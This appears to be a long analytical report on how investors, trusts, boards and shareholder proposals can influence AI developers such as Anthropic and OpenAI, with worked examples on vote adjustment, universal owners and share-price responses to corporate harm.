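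Critics worried that the override made the Trust useless. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Amazon and Google held shares without votes, though some critics feared they would use the override.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the listing documents on his blog, thezvi, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The employees' Class E shares, which carry votes only on special matters, contribute to this power. The number each employee gets depends almost entirely on how many ordinary shares that person has pledged to charity.

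The Trust is therefore better protected from outside investors than from the people it oversees. If the trustees tried to remove a popular chief executive for taking too many risks, the founders and staff could act together against them. The pledges may favour employees who care about Anthropic's mission, but those employees might still trust Amodei's judgement over the trustees'. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks well suited to running a company but not designed for AI safety.

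If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the founders' special share without payment. Class A holders would then decide general matters and elect the minority of directors that the Trust does not choose. They could not replace those directors quickly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board would split into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors' terms would end each year.

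### Who can enforce a public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against wider interests. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, not the other people affected by the company's conduct. The shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. For Anthropic, 2% would have cost about $22 billion at the offer price, so the $2 million threshold applies. Fairly small funds could meet it, but few would want to sue a company for putting shareholders' returns first.

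Shareholders who sued would probably lose anyway. Under the business judgement rule, courts do not second-guess directors who decided carefully and had no conflict of interest. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, therefore casts doubt on whether the law can hold directors to account if they abandon the public purpose. The duty does protect directors who want to be careful. Anthropic's directors could point to the charter if shareholders sued them for postponing a profitable model, but they could also release it early and say that they had weighed the risks.

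The Trust has a similar weakness. According to its legal advisers, Anthropic itself and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough stakes can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift* notes that such shareholders might sue trustees who harm the company, but would presumably not sue those who allow unsafe, profitable products.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI, according to Altiorem's *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, and can appoint and remove every director. Its safety committee can veto decisions that affect safety. Because the Foundation is a charity, state attorneys general can enforce its duties. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to approve the October 2025 restructuring that created this arrangement.

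This is formally a stronger check than Anthropic's, but overlapping boards weaken it in practice. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reported that nearly every director of the Foundation is also a director of the company. Someone who approved a release as a company director is unlikely to veto it as a Foundation director.

### Reading a vote when insiders dominate

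At a company whose founders hold most of the votes, the published result of a vote is a poor guide to what other shareholders want. It is easy to correct. Let S be the proposal's share of the votes cast and I be the insiders' share. If all the insiders voted against it, its support among everyone else was

S / (1 − I)

For example, a shareholder proposal gets 20% of the vote at a company where insiders cast 52% of the votes, all against (the figures are invented). The other shareholders cast the remaining 48%, so the proposal won 20/48, or 42%, of their votes. That is close to a majority of outside votes, despite the low total. The proposal would have failed even if every outsider had supported it.

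When insiders vote in favour, as they usually do when directors stand for re-election, the published figure overstates outside support, which is then (S − I)/(1 − I). At the same company, a director who gets 90% of the vote has 38/48, or 79%, of the outside votes.

The insiders' share has to be calculated from the votes cast, because insiders nearly always vote and many small shareholders do not. If insiders hold 45% of all votes and cast them all, while other shareholders cast only four-fifths of theirs, insiders account for 45/(45 + 44), or 51%, of the votes cast.

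At Anthropic, the founders have about 61% of the votes, so a proposal they all opposed could get only 20% of the total vote and still have majority support among the remaining shares. Employees and early backers hold some of those shares, so the result would not cleanly measure public shareholders' views. The directors could ignore it, though they might prefer to negotiate with large funds before the vote.

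### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors had almost complete legal independence from investors, but this did not protect them. The business was a subsidiary of a nonprofit, and the directors' only duty was to the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft owned 49% of the business and had committed up to $13 billion, but could not appoint or remove the nonprofit's directors. Investors had agreed to cap their profits, in some cases at 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI advised them to think of an investment "in the spirit of a donation".

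OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly in part because of concerns about safety. Microsoft promised jobs to all of OpenAI's staff, and about 700 of the 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them owned shares that they had hoped to sell to outside investors, who were now pulling out of the deals and considering writing down OpenAI's shares to zero. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power, and Altman once said that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI.

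Microsoft was central to the negotiations for Altman's return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. In February 2024 employees sold shares to Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, in a deal valuing OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

*Amoral Drift* attributes the board's defeat to "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who also have a large stake in future profits. They have more power than ordinary shareholders, who can only sell or complain, because employees can leave and a supplier of computing power can halt the work. OpenAI paid them in shares, which gave those it depended on most a reason to want higher profits.

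The chapter describes this as partly speculation. Employees may have signed because they liked Altman, or because the board barely explained its decision. A commenter on *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important* (2024) suggested that talent and fascination with the technology may have mattered more than capital. The staff could have had all these motives at once, and nobody can tell how many would have signed if they had owned no shares. The directors' legal powers were clearly not enough once both the staff and the main supplier opposed them.

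Investors later used funding contracts to change OpenAI's structure. Those who bought into its October 2024 round could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led the next round in 2025, could cut its investment if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI argued that it could not fund what it wanted to build through donations and capped-profit investment. The October 2025 restructuring removed the profit caps, but the nonprofit kept its power to appoint the directors.

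### What private backers can demand

A private investor can negotiate terms before handing over any money, unlike someone who buys shares on an exchange. One common term is payment in stages. Amazon has committed up to $33 billion to Anthropic, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and part of that depends on milestones. Investors usually choose commercial milestones, but they could make a payment depend on the developer passing an outside safety test or security audit. If the developer failed, they would keep that payment without having to win a vote.

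Private investors also ask for board seats. Before Anthropic's listing, investors with preferred shares could elect one of its five directors. Venture capital firms often get such seats and use them to stay close to management. But their business depends on a few enormous successes that pay for many failures, which gives them a reason to encourage risk.

Supplying computing power can give a backer more influence than a board seat, but a threat to withdraw it is weaker if the developer has alternatives. Anthropic has signed contracts to spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft, so it depends less on any one of them than OpenAI did on Microsoft in 2023. However, Anthropic must pay "regardless of actual usage", so a long pause would leave it paying for computers it was not fully using. That would make a pause unattractive even without pressure from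 its suppliers.

All these levers are strongest when a developer is short of money and has few other offers. OpenAI is currently more open to conditions than Anthropic because OpenAI is still raising money from private investors, while Anthropic has plenty of cash. Private investors' special rights normally end when a company goes public, because their preferred shares become ordinary ones. People who want OpenAI's backers to insist on safety conditions may therefore have only until its planned listing next year.

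The backers would also have to want such conditions. OpenAI's backers used their influence to bring back the chief executive and lift the limits on their profits. Google and Microsoft have a further conflict of interest, because they sell AI models that compete with those of the companies they fund.

### Barriers against profit and barriers against safety

The founders' votes can shield a company from investors who demand faster releases, but they can just as easily defeat a proposal for more safety testing. This can hurt shareholders too, as it did at Meta. For years the company resisted activists who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, where its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue. Shareholders bore the cost of a problem that some of them had pointed out but could not make the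 company fix, though adopting their proposals might not have avoided the settlement.

The case for the barriers comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used the term "amoral drift" for listed companies' tendency to drop their social commitments. They imagine a bidder who offers to buy a company at a higher price and make it more profitable by abandoning its commitments. Each shareholder knows that their own decision will hardly affect whether the bid succeeds, so even those who would rather keep the commitments are tempted to sell.

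Suppose someone owns 100 shares in a careful AI developer and a bidder offers $2 a share above the market price, so selling would bring in an extra $200. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that this person's decision settles the outcome, they should refuse only if keeping the company careful is worth more than $200 million to them. Almost nobody values it that highly, so the bid could succeed even if most shareholders would rather it failed. To keep their jobs, managers who fear such a bid may run the company less carefully.

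Hart and Zingales suggest that founders who want to prevent this could use shares with extra votes, charter rules that forbid the bad conduct, or a board that, like a charitable foundation's, shareholders cannot easily remove. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves from unwanted bids in a similar way. But a company could require the founders' consent for a sale and still let outside shareholders decide proposals on testing or disclosure. A shareholder who votes for more safety testing is not giving up a $200 payment, so the temptation that worries Hart and Zingales is much weaker. The Class F share covers both kinds of vote, which is more protection than the argument about takeovers justifies.

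Another objection is that people who can ignore investors may harm their own cause. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced it would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold Unilever shares from their pension funds.

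Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, though the six-month fall reflects too much other news to measure the board's effect. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, the opposite of what the board had wanted. In 2025 it spun off its ice cream businesses. Jesse Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where directors who worried about safety lost their seats and Altman stayed.

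Fried preferred Anthropic's structure because a large majority of its investors could remove the Trust. He expected this to keep the trustees from going too far, since they would back down rather than be removed. He was speaking in June 2026, before the prospectus was public. If the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust without outside investors, the trustees have more reason to worry about the staff's views than the shareholders'. His argument also rests on very few cases, since only three companies have tried anything like this and Anthropic's version has never faced a serious dispute.

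*Amoral Drift* accepts that pressure for profit can weaken a company's mission but argues that AI developers have guarded against the wrong people. If employees and suppliers are the main source of that pressure, taking votes away from shareholders does little to relieve it. The chapter suggests tying employees' share awards to safety, so that they would receive fewer shares after an accident. It concedes that someone would have to measure safety, and that three-year awards would not make anyone careful about a danger ten years away.

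The chapter also considers bonds that investors could use to support a developer's mission. One kind does not have to be repaid if the company meets its social goals. Another pays low interest but turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the existing owners and give them a reason to object to abandoning it. A developer could use the money to pay staff in cash instead of shares. The main problem the chapter raises is that private start-ups might not be able to reach enough ordinary investors willing to accept such terms. Anthropic no longer has that problem because it can sell to the public, but buyers would still have to accept lower returns than they could get elsewhere.

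*Determining the power of investors* raised the possibility that AI companies were already free of investors' influence, in which case it would matter little whether investors understood the dangers. Anthropic's listing supports this view as far as votes are concerned. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had predicted that the company's duty to the public could lead some investors to value its shares less. Investors instead paid more than the original price range for shares that could not outvote the founders, so OpenAI has little reason to offer its future shareholders more voting power.

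Votes are only one source of influence. Developers also need money, computing power and staff, and the people who supply these mostly gain when the company grows faster. The barriers at Anthropic and OpenAI don't change that. They mainly weaken votes, which are the easiest tool for a shareholder who wants a developer to slow down. So the barriers probably keep out more pressure for safety than their designers intended, though the loss is small as long as few shareholders would use their votes that way.

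## Shareholder proposals, private pressure and funds that own the whole market

Shareholders who cannot outvote an AI developer's founders can still file shareholder proposals, which are resolutions put to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Anyone with a modest stake can file one, and in the United States they are usually advisory. Large investors can also press managers in private. The largest own shares in nearly every listed company, so a careless developer may cost them money on their other holdings. Neither proposals nor private pressure gives investors control, so both work only if managers choose to give way.

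### From filing to vote

Versions of Rule 14a-8, a federal rule, have governed shareholder proposals since 1942. To use it, a shareholder must have owned at least $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. The shareholder sends the company a proposal of up to 500 words, months before the annual meeting. The company often offers the shareholder something in return for withdrawing the proposal. If they cannot agree, the company must print the proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to shareholders before the meeting, unless one of 13 grounds for leaving it out applies. Under the rule, the company must show that one of these grounds applies, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026).

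One of those grounds is that a proposal concerns "ordinary business", meaning everyday decisions that belong to managers. Westcott (2026) found in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* that companies used this ground for 42% of the environmental and social proposals they left out that year. A developer could easily use it to exclude a proposal telling it how to test its models. A request for a report on how the board oversees AI is less likely to be excluded, which is probably one reason so many AI proposals ask for reports.

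If the proposal reaches the ballot, the board prints its objections alongside it. Many funds then consult proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote. The two largest are Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis.

A company does not have to act on a shareholder proposal that wins a majority if the proposal is only a request. Amendments to a company's bylaws, by contrast, are binding (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Shareholders usually choose requests because state law generally leaves the running of a company to its directors. If a board ignores a majority vote, shareholders may vote against the directors the following year, but this threat is weak where founders choose the directors. Only about 7% of the proposals voted on in 2026 won a majority, according to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

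### The rules in late 2026

Until November 2025, a company that wanted to leave out a shareholder's proposal usually asked the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, to confirm they would not object. The company and the shareholder generally treated the answer as final. The staff then stopped giving their views on nearly all such requests, and on 14 August 2026 they stopped replying altogether, as Debevoise's *SEC Ends Rule 14a-8 No-Action Review Process* (2026) reported. Companies must still tell the SEC and the shareholder what they intend to leave out, but a shareholder who disagrees now has to go to court.

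Most companies did not take advantage of this. By Westcott's count, companies left out 22% of proposals in 2026, down from 24% the year before. Amazon was an exception. According to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026), it tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025. The SEC's staff agreed on only five, shareholders withdrew three, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. One of the proposals it left out was on responsible AI. The investors behind it campaigned against several directors in protest, but other shareholders backed those directors by large majorities.

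Shareholders filed six lawsuits over excluded proposals during the 2026 season. There had been fewer than 30 in the previous 50 years, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process* (2026). Three of the six were settled, two ended in the companies' favour and one ended in the shareholder's, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Taking a dispute to the SEC's staff cost a shareholder very little, while a lawsuit can cost far more than a small holding is worth. The revised process therefore favours large pension funds over the religious orders and small funds that file many of the AI proposals.

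On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing Rule 14a-8, its rule on shareholder proposals. It argued in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that the rule exceeds its legal authority and that state law and each company's own documents should govern these proposals. Public comments closed on 20 November. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner considered adoption likely because Republican appointees hold every filled seat on the Commission, but it expected opponents to sue. The change will probably come too late to affect the 2027 annual meetings.

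Without the rule, shareholders could still raise a proposal at a meeting, but they would have to send out their own voting materials unless state law or the company's own documents said otherwise. Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule* describes a second change that would make winning even harder. Most shareholders vote by returning the company's card, and the change would let the company use those cards to vote against a proposal it had left off them, unless the shareholder ticked a box to forbid this. If, hypothetically, holders of 60% of the votes returned the card without ticking the box, the company could defeat the proposal however the other shareholders voted.

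Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027, whatever the SEC does (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). New shareholders at Anthropic may lose that right before they can use it, because someone who bought shares on the first day of trading cannot meet even the one-year holding requirement until November 2027.

Some states have also made filing harder. Texas law lets companies such as SpaceX accept proposals only from shareholders who have held $1 million of shares, or 3% of the company, for at least six months. These shareholders must also ask the holders of at least 67% of the shares for their votes. The $1 million minimum is 40 times what the federal rule requires of someone who has held shares for a year. Companies have to opt in, and Dell did so in 2026 after shareholders approved its move to Texas.

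### What AI proposals ask for

*A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (Mishra, 2025) summarises ISS's count of AI proposals from 2022 to mid-2025, including those at companies for which AI is a core business. Most of the proposals concerned social matters such as misinformation, privacy, child safety, surveillance and jobs. Others asked for board oversight of AI or for details of the energy and water that data centres use. Average support fell over the period, though less sharply than for social and environmental proposals in general, except on environmental topics.

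In 2026 the number of AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta reached double figures for the first time, but their average support fell to 7.6%, from 9.8% in 2025 and 21.4% in 2024, according to Glass Lewis. The table gives some of the results, and its right-hand column estimates support among other shareholders at Alphabet and Meta.

| Company | Request | Share of votes | Estimate without founders' special shares |
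| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft (2025) | Report on whether customers misuse its AI and cloud services to violate human rights | Over 26% | One vote per share |
| Amazon | Explain how it will meet climate targets despite AI data centres | 18.4% | One vote per share |
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of data used for AI | 12.2% | 38% |
| Meta | The same | 10.2% | About 30% |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 29% |
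| Alphabet | Explain how it will meet climate targets despite AI data centres | 7.3% | 23% |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for overseeing AI | 3.7% | 12% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 5% |

The estimates for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), which assumes that every ten-vote share opposed the proposals. The Meta estimate is based on the same assumption about the 60.8% of votes its founder controls, and uses a turnout of 92%.

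Amazon shareholders also voted on a proposal for a council of workers to advise on AI, which got 0.001% of the vote. Someone may have raised it at the meeting itself, after nearly all shareholders had voted, and Westcott notes that Amazon had one such proposal. This is a likelier explanation than Glass Lewis's, which is that investors don't like to overrule boards.

In an early vote on AI in February 2024, more than a third of the votes at Apple backed a trade union federation's request for a report on the company's use of the technology. Sustainalytics' *Investor Views on AI Oversight* (2025) examined 15 proposals on AI oversight at American companies and found average adjusted support of 30%, almost double that of other recent proposals. Support from outside shareholders has therefore been higher than the published percentages, but the proposals rarely win even on the adjusted figures.

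The topics that ISS, Glass Lewis and Westcott list don't include catastrophic accidents or the loss of human control over an AI system. The closest are requests for board oversight and, in ISS's list, proposals about weapons. Microsoft's vote on military customers is about people misusing a product that works as intended. The groups that file AI proposals are mostly religious investors, unions, climate-minded funds and conservative campaigners, and they ask about issues they cared about before AI. The results are therefore weak evidence of how investors would vote on, for example, outside tests for dangerous abilities. The weak support for Alphabet's oversight proposal is not encouraging, though some investors may simply have thought the audit committee was too busy.

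Founders' votes can also keep a proposal from coming back. Under Rule 14a-8, a company may leave out a proposal on a subject that shareholders have voted on within the past five years if it got too little support the last time. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. At Alphabet, the ten-vote shares account for about 68% of votes cast, so reaching 15% takes 46% of the remaining votes and reaching 25% takes 77%. The proposal on AI data got 12.3% in 2025 and 12.2% in 2026. After two votes it needs 15%, so Alphabet could leave it out in 2027 even though more than a third of the remaining votes supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts, however, that it will qualify again that year.

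### The fading support of proxy advisers

According to Westcott, ISS supported 72% of environmental and social proposals in 2021, 55% in 2024 and 18% in 2026, excluding proposals from conservative groups. The steepest drop came between 2024 and 2025, when average support for AI proposals at the three big technology companies also more than halved. ISS's advice probably explains part of the fall in support for AI proposals, but the proposals also changed from year to year, and large funds were losing interest in social proposals of every kind.

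In 2026, ISS backed the proposals on AI data that the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed at Alphabet and Meta. They did better than left-leaning investors' proposals on misinformation and surveillance, which ISS opposed. Privacy appeals to people on both sides of American politics, and a proposal on catastrophic risk might too if its sponsors kept other causes out of it.

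Since 2025, Glass Lewis's policy has been to consider recommending votes against directors whose poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders. The policy would not apply to near misses, or to harm to other people that cost the company nothing.

Several states have tried to restrict proxy advisers, most by requiring a written financial analysis whenever an adviser opposes a company's board. Courts have blocked enforcement of some of these laws against ISS and Glass Lewis. But in 2025 the shareholder group As You Sow responded to the Texas law by temporarily changing its voting guidelines to support management on every vote at Texas companies.

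### Whether proposals change anything

In mid-2025, Alphabet agreed to set up a risk and compliance committee to settle a lawsuit in which shareholders accused its directors of exposing it to antitrust penalties. It created the committee that October and cited it when opposing a shareholder proposal to give the audit committee responsibility for AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls this the only proposal that can be said to have moved the company, but the lawsuit is a much better explanation for the new committee. Texas now lets companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the shares before bringing this sort of lawsuit.

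Microsoft's case is similar. In August 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft cut off some services to the unit in September and credited that reporting. Employees had also been protesting. The human rights proposal, which won over 26% of the vote three months later, may have added to the pressure, but Microsoft would probably have acted without it.

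The shareholders behind that proposal have filed it again for the meeting on 8 December 2026. According to their statement, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares, up from $80 million the year before. Their stake is still less than 0.01% of the company, so their influence depends on persuading other shareholders. The board has recommended voting against all four shareholder proposals at the meeting.

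Vote results don't include proposals that shareholders withdrew after a company made concessions. Westcott found that shareholders withdrew about a quarter of environmental and social proposals in 2026. Two investors withdrew proposals at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, probably because the company had agreed to something after ISS recommended voting for them. Such concessions are real effects, but often the company agrees only to publish a new report. Companies also concede most readily what they already planned to do, so it is easy to overestimate what a proposal achieved.

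Shareholder proposals asked Alphabet, Amazon and Meta to report on how they would keep their climate promises while building so many data centres. All three replied that they already published enough, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. A developer that already publishes safety reports could reject a similar request about AI accidents on much the same grounds.

### Pressure in private

Big investors can usually meet a company's managers and directors without filing a shareholder proposal. In 2023 Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, published its expectations that boards take responsibility for AI, be open about how their companies use it and manage its risks. A coalition of investors interested in ethical AI had $8.5 trillion under management by February 2024, according to Mishra.

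Outsiders can't easily tell what such meetings achieve, because companies rarely say that an investor changed their minds and investors have reasons to exaggerate their influence. If managers refuse a request, the investor can vote against the directors, file a proposal or sell its shares. Alphabet's founders control 52.7% of its votes, while BlackRock, the largest outside holder that Alphabet discloses, has 2.5%. BlackRock may therefore embarrass Alphabet's managers with a warning, but it can't force them out.

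American rules also discourage large funds from making threats. In February 2025 the SEC's staff said that an investor with more than 5% of a company may count as trying to influence control if it makes its votes conditional on a demand. An investor that counts as doing so cannot use a short disclosure form and must report its dealings in much more detail. This would be a serious burden for an index fund manager with stakes above 5% in thousands of companies, so the largest funds tend to explain their views without making explicit threats.

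Hedge funds face fewer such worries and often get results. In 2026 Starboard Value urged the travel site TripAdvisor to cut costs by adopting AI faster, and won four of ten board seats in a settlement. Another fund pressed Snap, the owner of Snapchat, to do the same. Snap later announced that it would lay off 16% of its full-time staff and use more AI, though it might have done so anyway. But these funds wanted companies to use more AI, sooner, and they had a financial reason to fight for it, which few shareholders worried about AI safety have.

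### Why voting could work where selling fails

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, nonetheless finds that in competitive markets, voting does more than selling shares to make companies behave well. Its model assumes that investors care at least slightly about other people. If most shareholders care a little, a vote produces the result that is best for society, while selling usually does not.

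The reason is that a vote matters only when it decides the result, and then it decides everything at once. Suppose a careful choice costs a company c and spares outsiders an expected harm of h. A shareholder owns a fraction s of the company and values a dollar to someone else at λ dollars. In a simplified version of the argument, this shareholder votes for the careful choice if

λ[h − (1 − s)c] > s·c

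The left side is the gain to other people, after subtracting what the other shareholders lose. The right side is the voter's own loss.

Large personal stakes make careless decisions more tempting. The developer in the earlier example is worth $1 trillion, and releasing a model early would gain it $1 billion and cause an expected $3 billion of harm. If it would not have to pay for any of that harm, someone with $100,000 of shares loses $100 if the company waits, while everyone else gains about $2 billion on balance. That shareholder should vote to wait if they would give up $1 to bring other people $20 million, and almost everyone would. A founder with 2% of the company would lose $20 million by waiting, and should vote to wait only if they value a dollar for other people at least as much as about one cent for themselves.

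Someone who votes to wait pays the $100 only if the vote succeeds. If the person with $100,000 of shares sells them instead, they give up a holding they wanted, whether or not anyone else sells, and have almost no effect on the price.

The argument holds only if shareholders vote on the decision themselves, know roughly how large the harm and the cost are, and can bind the company. Outside shareholders of AI developers rarely have that power. Experts' estimates of the expected harm from releasing a model also differ by enormous factors, so investors who cared equally about other people could still vote on opposite sides.

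Most small investors also own shares through funds, whose managers cast the votes. These managers usually see it as their duty to maximise financial returns, so they may vote against proposals most of their clients would support. BlackRock and Vanguard now let some clients choose how funds vote on their behalf, which brings practice closer to the model. The low support for AI proposals among outside shareholders therefore doesn't refute Broccardo and her co-authors. Voters may have thought the reports weren't worth having, or fund managers may have ignored considerations their clients care about.

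### Owners of the whole market

Funds that consider only returns might still want AI developers to be careful. A universal owner is an investor, such as a large index fund, that owns a small share of nearly every listed company. When one of those companies harms another, the universal owner bears part of the loss.

Suppose a fund owns 7% of every listed company. A developer plans a risky launch that would add $100 billion to its own value but cost other listed companies $150 billion in expectation, perhaps through cyberattacks or a financial panic. An investor who owns 7% of the developer and nothing else gains $7 billion. The fund also gains $7 billion on the developer but loses $10.5 billion on its other holdings, for a net loss of $3.5 billion. It should therefore oppose the launch even if it cares only about its clients.

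A universal owner does not count all harm, however. Suppose the launch would cost other listed companies only $60 billion but do $500 billion of damage to people who own few or no shares. The fund would gain 7% of $40 billion, or $2.8 billion, so it should support the launch. Harm to governments, private companies and future generations affects the fund only to the extent that it lowers the profits of companies the fund owns. Some harms even raise those profits. For example, if AI pushes down wages, companies save money at their workers' expense.

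The argument can also support earlier release. A new model may make thousands of other companies more productive and earn its developer only a small part of the benefit. A universal owner would then want the model released sooner than shareholders who own only the developer would. Whether such an owner should want earlier or later release depends on whether the benefits or the risks to other companies are larger, and funds disagree about that as much as anyone else does.

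Even a fund that would lose $3.5 billion might do nothing, because the loss falls on its clients and the firm that manages it earns only a fee. At a hypothetical fee of 0.05% a year, the firm would lose $1.75 million a year in income. A campaign against a large developer could cost more than that in staff time and lost goodwill, and competing funds that track the same index would share the benefit without paying for it. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), argue that index fund managers therefore spend too little on overseeing companies and defer too much to those companies' managers.

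A firm like Vanguard runs many funds, and each has a legal duty to its own clients. A technology fund that owns the developer but few of the companies it might harm could gain from the same launch that hurts the firm's whole-market fund. In that case, voting every fund's shares the same way would hurt some clients.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because a fund that asks several competing developers to slow down may appear to be organising a cartel. In November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in competing coal companies to reduce output. Asking each developer separately for better security or testing is legally safer than asking them all to delay their models, although a joint delay may be what a universal owner most wants.

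### Rivals that own each other's shares

Developers may compete less fiercely when they have the same owners. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018) that American air fares were 3–7% higher because the same investors owned large stakes in competing airlines. Other economists have disputed the result. If it is right, index funds that own Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft might discourage an expensive race among them. There is little sign of this at Alphabet, whose capital spending rose 74% in 2025 to $91.4 billion, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, although it might have risen even faster with different owners.

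Some companies in the race also own shares in their competitors. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia all own part of Anthropic, and Alphabet's stake is roughly 9%. If Alphabet could take $10 billion of value from Anthropic by rushing out a model, it would lose about $0.9 billion on its Anthropic shares and gain $9.1 billion overall. A safety problem would have to cost Alphabet more than $9.1 billion to deter it, compared with $10 billion if it had no stake, so the stake makes it only slightly less eager to rush. Anthropic doesn't have the same incentive to hold back, because it does not own a comparable share of Alphabet.

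The business ties between these companies probably matter more. Anthropic has large contracts for computing power with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and it will need more computing power if it keeps growing. Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry. These shareholders earn money when Anthropic trains larger models, and again if its shares rise as a result. Nvidia has the least reason to want a slower race, since it can profit whichever developer wins.

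On balance, these holdings probably intensify competition between AI developers. They slightly reduce what Alphabet gains by beating Anthropic, but the same investors supplied some of the money and computing power that allow Anthropic to compete. A supplier might still press for caution if it feared that an accident at one developer would lead governments to restrict them all. Alphabet and Amazon have far more to lose from such restrictions than an ordinary Anthropic shareholder does, but they have no ordinary votes at Anthropic, so they would have to apply pressure as suppliers.

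## How share prices respond when AI or corporate conduct does harm

If an AI developer's share price falls whenever the company does harm, investors can put pressure on it without organising a boycott or winning a vote. The strength of this pressure depends on how much of the harm investors expect the company to pay for. Researchers have measured this for pollution, cigarettes and hacked computers, and more roughly for failures of AI.

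### What a price fall contains

When news of a harm comes out, traders estimate what it will cost the company. The fall in the company's value is roughly

expected fines and damages + repair costs + lost business + cost of tighter regulation

minus whatever investors had already allowed for.

Suppose a medical chatbot gives bad advice that does $10 billion of harm to patients (all figures are invented). Investors expect the developer to pay the patients $1 billion in damages, spend $0.5 billion on repairs, lose $1 billion of business and give up another $0.5 billion of profit under stricter rules. The developer's value should fall by $3 billion. That fall does not include the $9 billion of harm for which patients are not compensated.

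The share price also adjusts to the cost in stages. If patients file a lawsuit with a 25% chance of winning $4 billion, the company's value should fall by $1 billion when they file. It should fall by another $3 billion if they win, or regain the $1 billion if they lose. A researcher who measures only the price change on the day of the verdict would miss the initial $1 billion fall.

Economists usually call the lost business a reputational penalty. To estimate it, they take the total fall in market value and subtract the fines, damages and repair costs. The method is rough because any cost the researcher overlooks is counted as lost reputation.

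### Pollution and fraud

Pollution is a useful comparison because it mostly hurts people who have no dealings with the polluter. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) covers 283 cases at listed American companies between 1980 and 1991. In one, a storage tank at the energy company Kerr-McGee burst and spread radioactive gas over part of eastern Oklahoma, and people living nearby sued.

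The average abnormal return was −1.58% when the press first reported an allegation, and −1.92% when the first report was of a charge or lawsuit. Fines and damages averaged $9.43 million, but the median was only $600,000, so a few large cases account for most of the total. Clean-up and compliance cost an average of $59.97 million. Shareholders lost no more than these legal penalties would explain, so there was little sign that damage to companies' reputations added to the losses.

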